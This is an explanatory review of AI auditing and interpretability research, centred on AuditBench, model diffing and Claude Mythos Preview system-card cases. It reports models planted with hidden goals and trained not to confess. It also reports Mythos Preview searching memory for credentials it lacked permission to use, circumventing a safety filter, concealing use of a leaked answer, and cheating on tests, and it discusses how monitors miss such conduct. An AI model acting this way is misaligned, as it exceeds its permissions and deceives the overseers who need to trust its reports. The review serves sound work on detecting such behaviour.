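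The more basic objection is that nobody can observe whether the model believed it was in a test, so nobody can say how many of the flags are right. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept this and recommend the measure only for comparisons, such as between a test prompt and a more realistic version of it. In the blackmail test, the measure showed less awareness than the model openly expressed, because a random sample of 50 tokens often misses the short passage where the model mentions its suspicion.

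*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* compares the NLA's flags with scores from the Jacobian lens, a tool that works differently. Researchers scored about 94,000 positions in transcripts of Opus 4.6 by how strongly the words "fictional" and "simulation" appeared in the lens's output. The score separated positions the NLA had flagged from others with an AUROC of 0.853. This agreement makes it unlikely that most of the NLA's flags were made up, but it doesn't answer Šekrst and Geld's objection, because both tools could be reacting to the artificial style of the text.

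### AuditBench

Testing tools on one planted goal gives little basis for choosing between them. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviors in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. The behaviors include secretly favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions, making up citations about AI safety, and flattering every user. To plant each behavior, the researchers trained some models on example conversations that show it and others on 40,000 documents that describe it. They then trained the models not to confess, either by only showing them good answers or by using a method called KTO, which also penalizes confessions. Combining each behavior with each pair of training methods produced 56 models.

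Sheshadri and colleagues report that using KTO to train models against confessing made them confess less often. The success rate of attempts to make them confess fell from about 51% to about 2% for models trained on documents, and from about 9% to about 1% for models trained on conversations.

The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It could chat with the target model in all 13 set-ups, and in 12 of them it also had one extra tool. After investigating, it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them described the planted behavior. It ran 16 times for each target model in each set-up. The table gives the success rate for some of the tools, averaged over all the target models.

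| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Many varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Many varied conversations in which the model writes the user's turn | 53.2% |
| Many varied answers that the tool begins for the model | 51.6% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering the model toward honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't look at activations, so they aim to explain neither what a model uses nor everything it represents. Each uses a second model to write up to 100 prompts at a time. When the agent had to write its own prompts, the same three techniques were no better than chatting with the audited model.

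Five tools did use the model's internals. SAEs embody the full-coverage aim. Activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations, report what they can decode, whether or not the model uses it. Another tool was the logit lens. The last two steer the model, one toward honesty and one toward the state it is in when someone has begun a confession for it. Steering changes behavior directly, so it is closest to the functional aim. The effect of these tools depended on how the researchers had trained the target:

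| Behavior planted through | Training against confessions | Average effect of the five tools on success |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Good answers only | From 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Conversations | Good answers only | About the same, at roughly 34% |
| Documents | KTO | 3.5 points worse |
| Conversations | KTO | 3.8 points worse |

The tools that read or edit activations helped on the easiest models and slightly hurt on the harder ones. In the hardest group, which combined conversations with KTO, no tool of any kind beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. If real misaligned models resemble that group, none of these tools would help much with auditing them yet.

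Some successes don't show up in the averages. For example, one model argues against AI regulation when a user asks about specific laws. In the easiest group, the agent identified this in 1 of 16 runs by chatting and in 8 of 16 with the SAE. After seeing latents for regulation and criticism of governments, the agent asked about AI policy, and the model's answers revealed its bias. But activation oracles succeeded in 14 runs, and two of the prompting tools succeeded in 15 each.

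Another model praises everything that Anthropic researchers show it and treats other people normally. None of the five tools helped. Three of them read activations from 50 generic prompts, which presumably gave the model no reason to think it was talking to someone from Anthropic, so the behavior may have left no trace in those activations. Having the model write the user's side worked in 14 or 15 of 16 runs in the groups without KTO, because the model kept inventing users who said they worked at Anthropic, which revealed the trigger.

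### The gap between evidence and conclusions

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the agent by checking whether the tools' output contained enough evidence to identify the behavior. Tools that did well on this test often didn't help the agent. Sheshadri and colleagues found three reasons for this.

Agents sometimes ignored a useful tool. In two thirds of the runs where they could have had the model continue a text, they never did. Other tools sometimes distracted them. Models steered toward honesty often confessed to faults they didn't have, and agents spent their time following up these confessions. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents without them, and missed behaviors that ordinary chat would have revealed.

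Finally, agents often had good evidence and drew no conclusion from it. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that works only for the test cases. The SAE showed the agents latents for the input and output formats of programming contests, which was a strong hint. But they kept asking general questions about puzzles and code, and never checked whether the model was tailoring its code to the tests. It is much easier to see that a latent points to a known answer than to form a new hypothesis from a list of latents.

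This matters for the choice between the aims because a more complete explanation is also longer. The SAE's raw output was too long and noisy for the agent, so Sheshadri and colleagues had another model remove latents about syntax, as well as positions where the active latents had no common theme. The agent therefore never saw everything in the dictionary. A stronger agent might handle more, and the researchers think the gap may narrow as agents improve.

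AuditBench has other limits. The company Goodfire had trained the SAE on the original Llama model, so the SAE's dictionary would not necessarily include a latent for a behavior planted later. The researchers trained each behavior in directly, which may leave clearer traces than a goal that emerges gradually. The ten guesses are generous, and the scoring doesn't penalize wrong ones, so an auditor could accuse a harmless model of nine behaviors without lowering their score.

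### Examining only what fine-tuning changed

If developers have a copy of the model from before the suspect training, they can try to explain only how the two versions differ, an approach called model diffing. This makes full coverage much more manageable, because the difference may be small even when the model is very large. Sheshadri and colleagues describe work by Minder and colleagues, who gave an AI agent the differences between activations before and after fine-tuning. The agent inferred the subject of the fine-tuning much more accurately than agents that could only prompt the model.

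*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (2026) compares weights instead of activations. It subtracts each weight matrix before fine-tuning from the one afterwards and writes the result as a sum of simple parts, in order of size:

*W*after − *W*before = *σ*₁*u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + *σ*₂*u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + …

It then keeps only the largest part, on the assumption that the planted behavior is concentrated there. This did substantially better than earlier methods on AuditBench models trained on documents, but little better than the baseline on models trained on conversations.

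Weight differences exist whether or not a trigger has appeared, so in principle this approach can detect a mechanism that stays off during the audit and leaves no sign in the activations. However, the AuditBench test favors this approach, because Sheshadri and colleagues planted the behaviors with a method that limits each weight change to rank 64, meaning a sum of at most 64 parts. Ordinary training has no such limit, and its changes may be less concentrated.

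The same paper describes a method that needs no access to weights or activations. While the fine-tuned model writes, the method compares the model's score for each possible next token with a reference model's score and exaggerates the differences. Words that the fine-tuned model has learned to avoid can then appear in its output. The method performed as well as comparing weights. It also worked when the reference was a model with a prompt about safety instead of an earlier copy of the fine-tuned model, which is useful because auditors may not have an earlier copy.

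Both methods depend on the reference being innocent. If a goal arose in pretraining and both versions have it, the difference won't show it.

### Detecting harmful intent with probes

Some oversight looks for a danger that is already known, such as harmful intent in users' requests. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAEs help to detect this intent, including in requests unlike those used to train the detector. Linear probes did better and needed much less compute, and the team gave SAE research a lower priority partly because of this result.

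SAE latents are calculated from the activation, so they can't contain information about harmful intent that the activation lacks, and they lose whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct. They could still have generalized better than a probe, because a probe might learn accidental features of its training examples, such as typical phrases, while a latent for harmful intent might respond to the idea in any wording. The experiment was designed to reveal this advantage but didn't find it.

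*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion on other tasks. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) at first seemed good at revealing misleading correlations and poor-quality data, but simple methods without SAEs worked about as well.

These results fit Nanda's view that SAEs do worse than probes at detecting a known concept. They are less relevant to audits, where the difficulty is thinking of the goal to look for. They also don't in themselves support the functional aim, because a probe can succeed by reading information that the model doesn't use.

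### Labels and roles in Claude Mythos Preview

Some of the most useful cases come from bad behavior that nobody planted. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks, describes how the model once searched the memory of a running program for passwords and keys it didn't have permission to use. A latent that the researchers had labeled "unsafe and risky code" was active, and they steered the model in both directions along it.

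Strongly amplifying the latent greatly reduced the search for credentials, because the model often called the task unsafe and refused to continue. Suppressing the latent also reduced the search, but this was because the model didn't consider looking in memory and carried on with the task by ordinary means. Astral Codex Ten's account, in which suppressing such latents made the model more aggressive, doesn't fit this example. In some other settings, moderate amplification made the bad behavior more common and stronger amplification led to refusals.

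Anthropic suggests that the latent represents both the risky action and the idea that it is wrong. On this account, a little of the latent evokes the action, and a lot of it triggers a refusal. In support, the ten emotion directions most similar to the latent are all negative and intense, such as "disgusted" and "enraged", though the similarity is weak (a cosine of about 0.13). The label was correct, but the researchers couldn't predict from it what would happen if they turned the latent up or down. The effects of individual latents also often changed during the later stages of training, so an auditor can't assume that a latent has the same role in the next version of a model.

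Labels can also get a latent's subject wrong. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a latent that is active on passages of technical and scientific writing, which someone might reasonably label "technical exposition". But the words that the Jacobian lens associates with it include "fake", "fraud" and "suspicious", and the passages included hoaxes and April Fools' papers. With this latent suppressed in the blackmail test, 10 of 50 responses called the scenario a test, down from 28. Here the Jacobian lens, a functional tool, corrected the label of a latent from a full-coverage tool.

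Two full-coverage tools can also give different impressions of the same event. When a safety filter stopped Mythos Preview from writing a dangerous setting into a script, the model planned a way around it. Latents for evasion and secrecy were active, which suggested guilt, while explanations from a natural language autoencoder described the model as thinking that its workaround was legitimate. Anthropic concludes that the latents reflected the model getting around a check, not a belief that doing so was wrong.

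In a more serious case, an earlier version of the model saw the answer to its task in a database search. It used the answer without saying so and widened its stated uncertainty range to avoid looking suspicious. No worrying latents were active when it wrote the search, which suggests that it saw the answer by accident. Latents for cheating became active afterwards, and latents for avoiding suspicion were active as it chose the wider range. Reading activations helped to distinguish the accident from the cover-up.

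The system card also uses directions for emotions, which researchers found by comparing activations on stories about each emotion. Activation along the desperation direction rose before the model cheated on tasks it couldn't solve. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) suggests that the model may instead represent the situation, such as having few options left, and that the emotion direction may pick up only the part that people usually describe in emotional terms. If so, a monitor that relies on emotion directions would miss bad behavior in situations that people don't describe that way, such as a calm cover-up.

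The system card reports latents but not emotion readings for the cover-ups, and the reverse for the cheating on impossible tasks. Peiris suggests using both tools on both kinds of episode to see whether the emotion directions stay flat while latents for concealment are active. If they do, that would be a good example of what auditors miss when they look only for properties they thought of in advance.

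### Why no study compares the two aims directly

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* comes closest to a direct comparison. In one experiment, an AI agent judged 18 claims about what Claude Opus 4.6 was thinking in six transcripts, using either an SAE, an NLA or the Jacobian lens. The agent, the claims and the judge were the same each time. The lens, which needs far less computing than the other two, did about as well as the NLA on four of the six transcripts. It did much worse on the other two, scoring 4.5 against 10.0 and 6.0 against 9.9 out of 10. It did modestly better than the SAE on four claims and worse on one.

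One of its failures concerned the prompt that Opus 4.6 answered in Russian. According to the NLA, the model represented the user as Russian from the beginning. The lens showed nothing specifically Russian until the word "vodka", so the agent rejected the claim. The agent may have been wrong, but the answers that the experiment treated as correct came from the study that introduced NLAs, and depended on what NLAs had found. If the NLA was mistaken about the early tokens, the agent was right to reject the claim and the experiment wrongly counted this as a failure.

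Even if the answers were independent, a difference in scores wouldn't show which aim is better, because the tools differ in many other ways. An NLA writes sentences, an SAE gives a list of labels, and the lens gives single words. An NLA may also contain the same memorized information as the model under study. Results vary widely even among tools with the same aim. SAEs and NLAs are both meant to account for the whole activation, so a difference in aim can't explain why the NLA helped in the auditing game without training data and the SAE didn't.

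The planted goals also don't test the case where the aims disagree most, which is a goal that has no effect during the audit. The argument for full coverage depends on such goals. Researchers confirm that a planted goal is present by watching the model act on it. AuditBench tested every model in 50 scenarios written to bring its behavior out. If a goal drives behavior in situations an auditor can easily create, methods that pursue the functional aim can find it, and often so can someone who just talks to the model.

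A fair comparison would vary only the SAEs' training objective. Researchers could train two SAEs of the same size on the same text, one to rebuild activations and the other, like those of Braun and colleagues, to preserve the model's predictions. They could then label the features of both SAEs in the same way and give them to the same agent. The target models would need goals that stay dormant on every input the agent is allowed to try, and the SAEs' training text would have to exclude the triggers. Other models should have no hidden goal, so that false positives count against a tool.
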